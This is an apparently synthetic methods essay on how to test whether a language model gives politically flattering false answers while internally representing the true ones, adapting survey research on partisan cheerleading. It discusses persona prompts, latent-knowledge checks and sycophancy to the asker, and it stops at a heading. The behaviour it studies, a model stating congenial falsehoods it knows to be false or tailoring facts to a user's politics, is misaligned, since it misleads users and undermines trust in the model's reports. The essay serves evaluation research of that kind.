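# Testing whether a language model's political answers differ from what it internally represents as true

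## The question, and the survey experiments it borrows from

Some political questions have answers that anyone can look up, such as whether unemployment rose under a certain president or what share of the federal budget goes to defence. When a language model gets one of these wrong in a way that flatters a party, it may lack the right answer, or it may represent the right answer internally and still give the flattering one. Researchers who want to tell these two cases apart borrow much of their method from political scientists, who had the same problem with American voters and tried to solve it by paying them for correct answers.

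### One question and several routes to a wrong answer

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked people whether unemployment had gotten better, stayed about the same or gotten worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) recounts that about 30% of strong Democrats said unemployment had gotten better, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans. The partisan gap reversed in 1996. The budget deficit had shrunk sharply under Bill Clinton, and 39% of Democrats said so, compared with only 25% of Republicans.

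An answer is congenial to a party if it flatters that party, whether or not it is true. In 1988, the congenial answer for Democrats was "worse", which was false, and for Republicans it was "better", which was true.

A Democrat could have arrived at "worse" in at least three ways, and the interviewer would have recorded the same answer each time. She might have known that the rate had fallen but said the opposite to express her dislike of Reagan. Political scientists call this expressive responding, or cheerleading, which means giving a congenial answer to show support for a side without believing it. She might instead have not known what had happened to the rate and guessed in her party's favour, which is congenial inference. Such a guess can come from selective recall, such as remembering a factory closure but not a hiring boom, or from a rule of thumb that things go badly under Republicans.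 Or she might have sincerely believed that unemployment had risen because of something she had read in a newspaper or heard from a friend years before.

For a long time, most scholars assumed that survey respondents believed the answers they gave. The political scientist Larry Bartels, who analysed the 1988 answers in 2002, argued that differences this large could only come from bias in how partisans perceive the world.

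### Paying for correct answers

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested that reading with two experiments on the partisan gap, the difference between the two parties' average answers to the same factual question. If partisans believe what they say, a small payment for correct answers should leave the gap roughly unchanged, since they already think their answers are correct. If some of them are cheering for their party, the payment gives them a reason to say what they believe instead, and the gap should shrink.

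In an earlier version under the same title, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) start from a small model of what a respondent gains by answering. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one flattering to Democrats and one to Republicans. A respondent attaches a probability *p* to each answer being true. She gets some satisfaction from honesty, which the model sets equal to *p*. She gets a further satisfaction *c* from cheering if the answer flatters her own party, and a payment *I* if the answer turns out to be correct. The expected value of an answer is then

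(1 + *I*) × *p* + *c* × *e*,

where *e* is 1 for her own party's answer and 0 for the other. She gives whichever answer scores higher. Write *p* now for the probability that a Democrat attaches to the Democratic answer. She will give that answer whenever *c* is at least (1 + *I*) × (1 − 2*p*).

Suppose a Democrat thinks there is only a 10% chance that her party's answer is true (*p* = 10%). Without payment, she gives that answer anyway if *c* is 0.8 or more. A payment of *I* = 1 for a correct answer doubles the threshold to 1.6, so some people who would otherwise have given the party answer now give the one they think is true. At *p* = 40%, the same payment raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.4. At *p* = 50%, where she has no idea which answer is true, the threshold is zero with or without payment, because both answers are equally likely to earn the money. Payment for correct answers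 therefore works on people who are fairly sure that their party's answer is false, but has no effect on people who know they are ignorant.

Because of that second group, the researchers also pay respondents for saying "don't know". In the model, this response has a fixed value, which is some psychological benefit plus the payment. Bullock and colleagues give the example of a benefit of 0.5 and a payment of 0.75, for a total of 1.25. A Democrat at *p* = 50% who stands to gain *I* = 1 for a correct answer expects a value of 1 from either answer, plus *c* from the Democratic one. She now says "don't know" unless *c* is above 0.25, whereas before, even a mild taste for cheering was enough to decide her answer.

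The first experiment ran in October 2008 as part of a national internet survey. Bullock and colleagues randomly assigned 626 people to a control group or a payment group and analysed the 419 who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Everyone had 20 seconds per question, to discourage looking up answers, and nobody could choose "don't know". The ten political questions covered topics such as inflation and unemployment since George W. Bush took office, American deaths in Iraq, and the ages of the two presidential candidates. The researchers added two obscure questions, on the 1980 gold price and the year Bangladesh became independent, to check for cheating, and found little sign of it. In the payment group, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Bullock and colleagues estimated the expected value of a correct answer at about 17 cents.

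The researchers scored every answer from 0 (most favourable to Republicans) to 1 (most favourable to Democrats). Two of the ten questions showed no reliable gap between the parties without payment. One asked about the deficit under Bush, which members of both parties overwhelmingly said had grown. On the other eight, the average gap was 0.118 in the control group and 0.053 in the payment group, a fall of 55%. That figure therefore describes questions that already divided the parties, and may not hold for political facts in general.

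The second experiment, in 2012, used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants answered by moving a slider along a numerical scale, and an answer counted as correct if a bar covering a fifth of the scale overlapped the true figure. One group got a flat 50 cents. Another got a random amount between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. A third group got the same payment for correct answers and could also choose "don't know" for a fifth, a quarter or a third of that payment. Among the 795 partisans in the three groups, the average gap between the parties was 0.145 with the flat fee. It was 60% smaller (0.058) with payment for correct answers, and 80% smaller (0.028) with payment for both correct answers and "don't know". For unemployment under Bush, Bullock and colleagues translate these averages into gaps of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage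 points.

Larger payments generally shrank the gap further, though the gap was larger at 75 cents than at 10. The estimated gap disappeared at the top rates of a dollar for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know".

Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, give nearly identical figures from the published article, with the gap falling from 12% of the scale to 5% in the first experiment and from 15% to 6% in the second. The second experiment may exaggerate the reduction, however, because its flat-fee group was small, with 156 people before independents were excluded, and that group's gap of 0.145 may be on the high side. Before any payment was introduced, the gaps on the same ten questions averaged only about 0.09 across all the partisans who answered them. The first experiment had balanced groups and found a similar percentage reduction, which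 is somewhat reassuring.

### Asking without paying

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate, but it also shows them that the researchers want accuracy. Prior and colleagues separated these two effects in surveys of nationally representative panels in 2004 and 2008. Each survey had five economic questions, on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the number of people without health insurance. In 2004, some respondents earned a dollar per correct answer. In 2008, a third earned two dollars per correct answer, and another third were unpaid but read an appeal in which the researchers explained that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer "as accurately as you can".

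Their measure differs slightly from the partisan gap. They sorted answers into correct ones, errors that make the respondent's party look better and errors that make it look worse, and defined partisan bias as the difference between the two error rates. Across both years, payment lowered the bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. The following results are from 2008, when the appeal and the payment were tested side by side, and cover partisans whose questions did not mention President Bush.

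| Share of answers, 2008 | No appeal, no payment | Appeal only | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flattering own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors hurting own party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias (first row minus third) | 9.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |

The appeal worked about as well as offering two dollars, and Prior and colleagues recommend it to pollsters as a nearly free remedy. But according to Bullock and Lenz, short requests for accuracy had no clear effect in Bullock and colleagues' 2015 experiments or in two studies by the political scientist Adam Berinsky. The 2008 estimates are also rough, with standard errors of more than three points on the change in bias.

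In the middle row of the table, the appeal removed about two-thirds of the bias but raised the share of correct answers by only 0.2 points. People replaced errors that flattered their party with errors that hurt it. Prior and colleagues mention the possibility that a respondent who distrusts her first, partisan guess may overcorrect. Whether or not people overcorrected, the appeal did not reveal correct answers they had been withholding.

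With the 2004 payment, by contrast, the share of correct answers rose from 31.5% to 37.2%. We would expect this if some respondents had known the answer and held it back, or could work it out with more effort.

### What a smaller gap leaves open

Paying for "don't know" narrowed the partisan gap the most, but this result is also the easiest to misread. On their scale from 0 to 1, Bullock and colleagues gave Democrats and Republicans who chose "don't know" the same score, which is reasonable because neither had cheered for their party. But this means the gap shrinks as people choose "don't know", whether or not they know the correct answer. If no respondent knew what had happened to unemployment, and without payment they all guessed in their party's favour, the gap would be as wide as possible. A large enough payment for "don't know" would lead them all to choose it, and the gap would fall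 to zero even though none of them knew the correct answer.

Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. In the group that could earn money for answering "don't know", 47.8% of the answers were "don't know". The slider's bar covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had roughly a one-in-five chance of being right. Some participants got only a fifth of the full payment for "don't know", so anyone who could rule out even part of the scale would have earned more on average by guessing. Yet 46% of these participants' answers were "don't know". A few of them may have preferred a guaranteed payment, but most probably knew that they didn't know the answer. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, Bullock says "the partisan gap collapses" with even slight encouragement to admit ignorance.

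Paying for correct answers has a subtler version of the same problem. Bullock and Lenz distinguish cheerleading, in which respondents believe one thing and say another, from congenial inference, in which they lack a confident belief and form one with a partisan tilt. Payment can narrow the partisan gap by reducing either one, because it gives cheerleaders a reason to answer sincerely and guessers a reason to search their memories more evenly or doubt their rules of thumb. Bullock and Lenz conclude that researchers cannot tell the two apart with experiments of this design, as Bullock and colleagues had acknowledged in the 2015 article.

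Bullock and Lenz point out that an answer can look partisan without being motivated by loyalty. A respondent who sincerely wants to be right, but who remembers nothing about inflation in the 1980s except that Reagan was a Republican, may use her general opinion of Republicans as the best evidence she has. Paying her for a correct answer might strengthen or weaken the partisan lean in her response.

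Payment could also make answers less sincere, if respondents just say what they think the researchers will reward. If people assume that professors want liberal answers, payment should shrink the partisan gap most on questions whose correct answer favours Democrats. Bullock and Lenz checked the questions in the 2015 experiments that clearly favour one party and found the reverse. Payment cut the gap by 12 percentage points when the correct answer favoured Republicans and by 7 when it favoured Democrats.

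The best evidence that some people know the truth and say the opposite comes from a study by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, which did not pay people for correct answers. Shortly after Donald Trump's first inauguration, while the size of the crowd was in dispute, they showed people a photograph of his inauguration and one of Barack Obama's, and asked which had more people in it. Obama's crowd was plainly larger. Bullock and Lenz report that 15% of Trump voters picked the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Because the answer was on the screen and people didn't have to remember or infer anything, it is hard to explain this result without cheerleading.

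The 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues also supports this. Payment and the appeal reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics in general, who were the most likely to have had a correct answer to suppress. Still, Bullock and Lenz think partisans probably rarely believe one thing with confidence while saying another, mostly because confident beliefs about political facts are uncommon.

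### Where payment changed little

Later experiments have not always reproduced the large reductions. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a July 2020 experiment that asked 1,447 American partisans five questions about COVID-19, including whether the virus came from a Chinese laboratory and whether official counts exaggerated the deaths. Without payment, the parties' accuracy differed by 29 percentage points on average. Offering 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and offering a dollar raised it by 3. On a second set of questions, about subjects such as unemployment, climate change and voter fraud, the same offers raised accuracy by 5 and 4 points respectively.

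These payments were about as large as the ones that had halved the gap earlier, but the procedure differed. Before each question, respondents chose a news report to read from five sources, some of them partisan, and the partisan reports sometimes left out the relevant fact. A Republican who has just read a Breitbart article may answer from it in good faith, with or without a payment. The topics were also live controversies on which party leaders repeated opposite claims every day, and sincere false beliefs may be more common on such topics than on the unemployment rate. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, used a similar search-then-answer design before the pandemic and did find that cheerleading inflated the divide, but only modestly.

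Incentives have also had little effect on whether people say they believe rumours. Berinsky offered some people an early end to the survey if they denied that Obama was a Muslim. Bullock and Lenz report that 42% of Republicans who got this offer still said he was, compared with 44% of those who didn't.

Another test avoids the problem of lookup by paying for forecasts. After a Trump election victory, the political scientist Matthew Graham asked partisans to predict the economy and paid some of them for being right. He found no evidence of expressive responding, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Forecasts differ from facts, though, because nobody can hide a correct answer that does not yet exist. Graham has since reviewed two decades of this research, and according to PoliSciData he wants experiments that isolate why people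 give partisan answers. Measuring how the partisan gap changes when people are paid for accuracy does not isolate the reason.

The survey evidence as a whole suggests that some partisan answers are insincere and that the proportion varies a great deal by topic. It also suggests that how much the partisan gap shrinks when respondents are paid is a poor measure of that proportion.

### What changes when the respondent is a language model

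A model has no party membership and nothing obvious to gain from cheering for a side. It might still give a false but congenial answer when it has the right one available, and the main reason to suspect this is how developers build these systems.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from books, websites, news and forums. That text includes the official unemployment figures and many claims that contradict them. After this stage, the model can usually continue a statistical bulletin with the right number and an angry political post with the wrong one, because each is a likely continuation of that kind of text.

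The second stage includes preference training, which means training the model towards answers that raters prefer. The raters may be people working from written guidelines, or they may be other AI models. In a common version a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a scoring function, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

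1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>))),

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually while keeping it from drifting too far from where it started.

Raters' politics can affect which answers they prefer. A rater who does not check the unemployment figures will tend to prefer the answer that sounds right, which for a partisan may be the one that suits their politics. Suppose, for illustration, that raters prefer a false answer that suits their politics to the true one 60% of the time. The scoring function will then give the false answer an advantage of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40, and training will push the model towards it. Raters from both parties might cancel each other out, but this is less likely if most of them lean the same way, or if the question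 reveals the asker's politics and raters reward answers that suit the asker. AI raters have whatever leanings their own training gave them. Guidelines that require factual accuracy push the other way, and may well outweigh these leanings on plain statistical questions. A model could pick up its raters' politics in this way, but this does not establish that any particular model has.

The score depends only on the text of the answer, so training can raise it in two ways. It can change the model's final output and leave most of the earlier computation as it was, in which case the model may still represent the correct figure internally. Or it can alter the stored information itself, leaving no correct figure to suppress. The first outcome resembles the cheerleader and the second the sincere believer, and the model's answers alone may not distinguish them any better than a survey does.

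A language model turns each word or fragment of a word into a long list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the list through a series of layers that each modify it. These numbers are called activations, and anyone with full access to the model can record them for every word at every layer. Prior and colleagues designed their experiments around the fact that they could not observe what respondents held in memory. Researchers can observe a model's activations directly, but they have to work out what the numbers mean. A pattern that separates true statements from false ones might track truth, or it might track how often people write such sentences, or which party tends to write them.

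Researchers can also assign the respondent's politics. Instead of finding Democrats and Republicans to survey, they can prompt a model to adopt an identity, or persona, for instance with "respond as a conservative Republican". They can then ask the 1988 unemployment question under a Democratic and a Republican persona, and the difference between the answers is a partisan gap within a single model. This is convenient but can mislead, because a model that answers "worse" as a strong Democrat might be faithfully imitating how strong Democrats answered in 1988, which is what the prompt told it to do.

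### What an override claim asserts

The survey term "expressive responding" includes a motive, which is to show support for a side. The term "override" leaves out the motive, so using it doesn't require settling whether a language model can have one. An override is a false stated answer that favours a group, given while the model has latent knowledge of the correct answer. A stated answer is what the model says in reply to a question. Latent knowledge is a correct answer that the model can be shown to hold, whether or not it states it in a given setting.

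An answer must be false to count as an override. Suppose a model under a Democratic persona replies that unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988. Public statistics show that this is false. If the model had said that unemployment fell, the answer would not be an override, even though it suits Republicans, because it is true. A refusal or an "I don't know" is not an override either, because it is not a false answer, though it may still conceal knowledge.

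The false answer also has to favour a group. "Worse" favours Democrats here because a Republican was president. But models make ordinary mistakes, and about half of their mistakes on questions like this would favour a given party by chance, so one such answer is weak evidence of a tendency. To show a tendency, a researcher has to compare the error rate on questions where the false answer favours the party with the error rate on questions where it hurts the party, much as Prior and colleagues did with their respondents.

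The last condition, that the model holds the correct answer, matters most, and it was difficult to establish in the survey experiments. If the same model, asked plainly and in several different wordings, keeps answering that unemployment fell from about 7% to about 5.5%, that is fairly strong evidence that the condition is met. It shows that the model can produce the fact, but not whether the fact was active in the computation while the persona's false answer was forming. Answering that question is the reason to look at activations.

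A smaller partisan gap is not a substitute for this evidence. If a request for accuracy makes both personas say "I don't know", the gap disappears, as it did for the Mechanical Turk workers, even though the model may never have represented the figure internally. If the request replaces errors that favor the persona's party with errors that hurt it, the gap also narrows, as it did under the 2008 appeal, even though no more answers are correct.

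## Choosing the questions and establishing what the model knows

To test whether a model's political answers differ from what it internally represents as true, a researcher needs questions on which a false answer would make a political party look good, and evidence that the model can answer them correctly. A model can also answer wrongly because the question is ambiguous or because it never learned the answer, so the researcher has to rule out both explanations before the test.

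### Facts that divide the parties

The test needs questions with factual answers, so it cannot use policy opinions. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage has no true answer, so a model that takes a party's side on it is not contradicting anything it represents as true. This requirement rules out many of the usual measures of political bias in language models, such as the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire made up of opinion statements. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, leaves out subjective and widely debated items for a similar reason. One of its example propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%.

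Many checkable facts barely divide the parties, however. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, pooled 162,083 responses to 187 factual questions from 47 American surveys between 1986 and 2016. For each question, they took the share of correct answers in the party that the fact favored and subtracted the share in the other party. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points and the median was 4.6. On 28% of the questions the gap was negative, meaning that partisans were less likely than their opponents to know a fact that favored their own side. If anything, that share is too low, because Roush and Sood counted the gap as positive whenever a question's partisan slant was debatable.

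The gaps ranged from −16 to +49 points. In 2012, 69% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans answered correctly when asked whether Barack Obama was born in the United States. In 2008, 45% of each party answered correctly about the estate tax. Political scientists had chosen many of the 187 questions because they expected the parties to differ, so experts are evidently not very reliable judges of which facts are partisan.

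It is safer to take the partisan divide from survey data, and to record how many people in each party chose each false answer. If partisans repeat a falsehood, a model could have picked it up in training. Labelling answers by hand is quicker. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* does this, for example by mapping "yes" to liberal and "no" to conservative on whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. There is also a set of 360 controversial statements labelled by expected partisan endorsement. Hand labels are probably good enough for deciding which side an answer would please, but they don't show that anyone would choose it.

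### Wording that creates a gap by itself

People who know the same fact can still answer some questions differently. Roush and Sood imagine two experts who both know that unemployment rose from 4.0% to 4.2% under a Republican president. The Democrat says it "got worse" and the Republican says it "stayed about the same", and both answers are defensible. Across the 187 questions, partisan gaps were about 6.6 points wider when the options were vague like this, a difference as large as the average gap. The range of options matters too. In one survey, the correct number of American deaths in Iraq, about 4,000, was the lowest of four choices that went up to 20,000, which made the correct answer look favorable to Republicans.

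The evidence on wording that encourages guessing is more mixed. Roush and Sood found no clear effect of phrases such as "do you think" or "based on what you have heard", though gaps were about 3 points narrower on questions with an explicit "don't know" option. They compared different questions from different surveys. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) instead randomly varied the wording in an experiment where 1,253 Mechanical Turk workers answered nine questions on subjects prone to misinformation.

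In the version most like a commercial poll, people were 35 points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. The gap was about the same (38 points) after Shen and colleagues removed lines such as "some people believe", which introduced the false answer. It fell to 21 points when they added a "don't know" option and an introduction telling people that it was fine not to know. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The share of correct answers also fell by about 6 points from the first version, because "don't know" counted as incorrect and some lucky guesses disappeared. They conclude that guessing by people who don't know the answer accounts for much of the gap in commercial polls. When another group rated each claim from 0 to 10 and only complete confidence in the truth counted as knowledge, the gap was about 10 points.

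Naming a party in the question also affects people's answers. In a 2012 survey, Shen and colleagues asked whether unemployment had gone down since the 2010 midterm elections, which it had, under a Democratic president. Some respondents read that Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections, and others read that Democrats had kept the Senate. The partisan gap in answers was about 4 points with the Republican reminder and 20 with the Democratic one.

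The question about Reagan's presidency could ask a language model whether the average US unemployment rate was higher in 1980 or in 1988, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Asking for the two figures is better, because a model is unlikely to guess both 7.1% and 5.5% by chance. Neither version should mention Reagan or ask whether things got "better".

### Balance, dates and controls

False answers should favour each party equally often. If the false answer favours Democrats on 80 of 100 questions and Republicans on the other 20, a model that makes random mistakes will make about four times as many pro-Democratic errors as pro-Republican ones. Comparing error rates instead of counts removes that problem, but the estimate from the 20 questions will still be noisy. "Yes" and "no" answers should be balanced too, because if the pro-Democratic falsehood is usually "no", a model that tends to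 say "no" will look partisan.

The facts must also fall within the period that the model's training data covers. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) asked three models about German parties' positions for the European election of June 2024. The models were released that April and May, so some of the positions may have been published too late to be in their training data. Ren and colleagues try to set their questions in years that the training data covers, because a model asked about a later year may reasonably infer that the world has changed. Fixed dates help because the answer to "has unemployment risen over the past year?" depends on what the model takes the current date to be.

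Non-political questions serve as controls. They should match the political questions in format and in how often the model answers them correctly without a persona. Bullock and colleagues included a few in their survey experiments, such as how many home runs the baseball player Mickey Mantle hit in 1961. With a model, controls show whether a prompt worsens recall in general. If a Republican persona raises the error rate by 10 points on both unemployment figures and baseball figures, the persona has made the model less accurate overall, and partisanship isn't needed to explain the errors.

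### What counts as knowing a fact

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as, roughly, what it consistently asserts under no pressure. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count a later false statement as a lie. If *B* is the belief, *S* the answer under pressure and *T* the truth, their definition of a lie requires *S* ≠ *B*, whether or not the belief is correct. An override requires that *B* = *T*, that *S* ≠ *T*, and that *S* flatters a group.

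Lachenmaier and colleagues set a stricter standard for consistency. They asked whether it was true that a party favoured some policy, then whether it was true that the party did not favour it, and sampled three answers to each question. They counted a strong correct belief only when all six answers were correct. A model that always answers "yes" gets three right and fails. A model that answers at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, passes 1 time in 64 on average, so 320 policy questions answered this way would still produce about five false passes.

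The reversed wording turned out to be necessary. GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% of the time when it was "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found the opposite bias in a different set of tests, where models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Researchers can't assume which way a given model leans, so they should ask each question in both wordings.

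Paraphrasing the questions identifies facts that the model retrieves only from a familiar wording. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 models, varying the phrasing, format, surrounding context and language. They also measured how far the model's internal state for each item moved between versions. Among the questions that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered correctly in their original form, its accuracy on other versions was 83.8% for items with stable internal states and 66.3% for items with unstable ones. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will retrieve the fact from a differently worded prompt.

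Repetition and paraphrase do little against systematic guessing, though. A model that lacks the unemployment figures and falls back on congenial inference may give the same answer every time in every wording, and on questions with two possible answers it will often be right. Asking for exact figures is one defence. Another is to ask about neighbouring facts, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose. Their score is

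*f* × (*f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f*<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1/m</sup>,

where *f* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>m</sub> are the same frequencies for *m* related questions. If a model always gets the 1988 unemployment rate right, but gets the rates for three nearby years right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, it scores about 0.71.

Xu and colleagues developed the score after finding that perfectly consistent answers can be fragile. They took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8%, which they took as a sign that many of the model's beliefs were brittle. That reading is risky for a researcher looking for overrides. An override is also a correct answer that changes under some kind of pressure, so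 discarding every fact whose answer changed would discard the overrides too.

The same caution applies to the test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) that challenges the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The paper's other test asks a further question whose answer depends on the claim. This is a safer check on knowledge because it applies no pressure. For example, a model that knows both unemployment rates should be able to say roughly how many people in a workforce of 100 million would have been unemployed in each year.

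Consistency can be a matter of degree. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and estimate it from a model's responses to prompts. They used 16 prompts per case, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. For the most capable models, one number per case predicted responses to prompts left out of the estimate well, but the predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The cases involved uncertain judgements, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, so the result may not carry over directly to remembered statistics. Still, stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number in capable models, and adding them to the baseline questions takes little extra effort. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shifted as a model reasoned at length, so a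 researcher should allow the same amount of reasoning when establishing knowledge and when testing for overrides.

A model that fails all these checks may still hold the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If a model ranks the only correct answer above three of four wrong ones, the share is 0.75. The definition averages this share over all paraphrases of the question, and a value of 1 is perfect knowledge. The answers' scores can come from the probabilities the model gives them or from a classifier trained on its activations.

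Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, using only the original wording to limit computation. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Passing the baseline checks is therefore good evidence of latent knowledge, but a model that fails them may have it too. Researchers should leave the questions a model fails out of the count of overrides, and can return to them later if they have access to its activations.

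### Whether the baseline is neutral

All of these checks rely on a neutral baseline, which is the model's answers when it is given no persona, no identity for the asker and no accuracy prompt (text that asks for correct answers or promises a reward for them). The definition of belief requires that the model be under no pressure in the baseline, but leaving out the obvious sources of pressure may not be enough to ensure this.

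Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 30 highly partisan survey questions and asked them which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models picked the option that Democrats prefer 75% of the time and the one that Republicans prefer 11% of the time. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the models picked the Democratic option only slightly more often, 87% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that what models say about the asker's wishes may not reflect the computation behind their answers. The slant may also be smaller on plain statistics than on questions from opinion surveys. But *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that two models gave more liberal answers to politicised factual questions when the user was female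 than when the user was male.

If the baseline leans towards Democrats, it will distort the list of known facts. The lean produces correct answers where the truth favours Democrats, even when the model is unsure, so some weakly held facts get onto the list. It has the opposite effect where the truth favours Republicans, so only firmly held facts are included. A Republican persona will then tend to get the weakly held facts wrong, and its errors will look like overrides. The facts that a Democratic persona would tend to get wrong are all firmly held, so it will look more accurate than it should.

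If a model knows 90% of the facts that favour Democrats and 70% of those that favour Republicans, the baseline alone can't show whether the gap comes from a slant or from a difference in difficulty. Lachenmaier and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when GPT-4o showed entrenched false beliefs about the left-leaning parties but none about the right-leaning ones.

Shen and colleagues argue that the best estimate of what human partisans know comes from questions whose wording nudges them towards the wrong answer, because a correct answer then reflects little partisan guessing. The same should hold for models. If a model's answer to a self-described progressive states that a Republican president cut unemployment, and gives the right figures, the model very probably represents that fact as true. A researcher can use such answers to confirm items on the list, but shouldn't require them for every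 item, since that would again remove the facts that could be overridden.

### Four measures

Suppose that a researcher puts the questions to a model under a Democratic and a Republican persona, and scores each answer on Bullock and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most favourable to Democrats. If *M*<sub>D</sub> and *M*<sub>R</sub> are the average scores under the two personas, then

partisan gap: *G* = *M*<sub>D</sub> − *M*<sub>R</sub>

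proportional shrinkage = (*G*<sub>before</sub> − *G*<sub>after</sub>) / *G*<sub>before</sub>

accuracy gain = share correct after − share correct before

congenial error difference = *E*<sub>for</sub> − *E*<sub>against</sub>.

"Before" and "after" mean before and after adding an accuracy prompt or making some other change. The last formula uses only questions whose answers the model knows. *E*<sub>for</sub> is the error rate on questions where the false answer favours the persona's party, and *E*<sub>against</sub> is the error rate on questions where the false answer hurts that party. Refusals and "I don't know" answers need a separate count.

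The following invented example has as many questions whose true answers favour Democrats as questions whose true answers favour Republicans. Each question has two possible answers, and the model internally represents the correct one as true. The table shows the Democratic persona, and the Republican persona is the same with the parties swapped.

| | Before | After, version 1 | After, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
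| Correct where the truth favours Democrats | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Correct where the truth favours Republicans | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Congenial error difference | 40 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Partisan gap | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before the change, the Democratic persona gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the other half, for an average score of 0.70. The Republican persona scores 0.30, so the gap is 0.40. After the change, the gap shrinks by 75% in both versions. In version 1, accuracy does not improve, because the model has only replaced errors that favor the party with errors that disfavor it. In version 2, accuracy rises by 15 points, as we would expect if the prompt had restored correct answers that the persona had displaced.

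The congenial error difference doesn't separate the two versions either. With two possible answers, a balanced set and no refusals, the partisan gap is the average of the two personas' congenial error differences. This measure is still useful because it can show which persona is responsible for the gap and it leaves out questions the model can't answer. But a claim that an accuracy prompt uncovered hidden knowledge needs the accuracy gain as well.

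These measures also need a fairly large set of questions. With 100 known questions on each side and an error rate of about 10%, the standard error of the congenial error difference is about 4 points, so a true difference of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sampling more answers to each question helps only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the set.

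## Asking the model for accuracy

Bullock and colleagues paid respondents for correct answers. The payment combined a promise, a signal that the researchers wanted correct answers, and a real gain for anyone who gave them. A language model has no use for money, so a researcher who wants to repeat the experiment on one has to decide which of these parts to copy.

### Three translations of the payment

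The most literal way to adapt the survey method of paying for correct answers is to promise the model payment in the prompt, for example 50 cents per correct answer. The prompt can also ask for accuracy without offering money, as Prior and colleagues did in their 2008 survey. A researcher can also reproduce the reward itself by training the model further with a reward for correct answers on facts unrelated to politics, then asking the political questions again.

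Promising a model payment in the prompt changes only the text that it processes. In Bullock and colleagues' formula, payment works by raising *I*, the gain from a correct answer. A model never receives the payment, and its parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts) stay the same whether it answers correctly or not. The promise can still affect the answer as a clue about what text should come next. It might suggest that the person answering is a careful exam candidate or a bored crowd worker. It might also suggest who is asking. If the model associates paid quizzes with academics, and academics with liberal views, the promise could push it towards answers that liberals like.

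A plain request for accuracy is also only text, but it does state what the researcher wants. It becomes ambiguous when the prompt includes a persona. "Respond as a conservative Republican, and be as accurate as you can" could mean that the model should give the correct unemployment figure, or that it should portray a Republican accurately.

Training comes closer to an incentive than any prompt does because it changes the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. But while offering survey respondents money didn't change what they remembered, training may change what the model knows, so the researcher has to repeat the checks on latent knowledge afterward. The rewarded facts must also be unrelated to the test questions, since rewarding the right unemployment figure would just teach the model that figure.

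### Promised tips and threats

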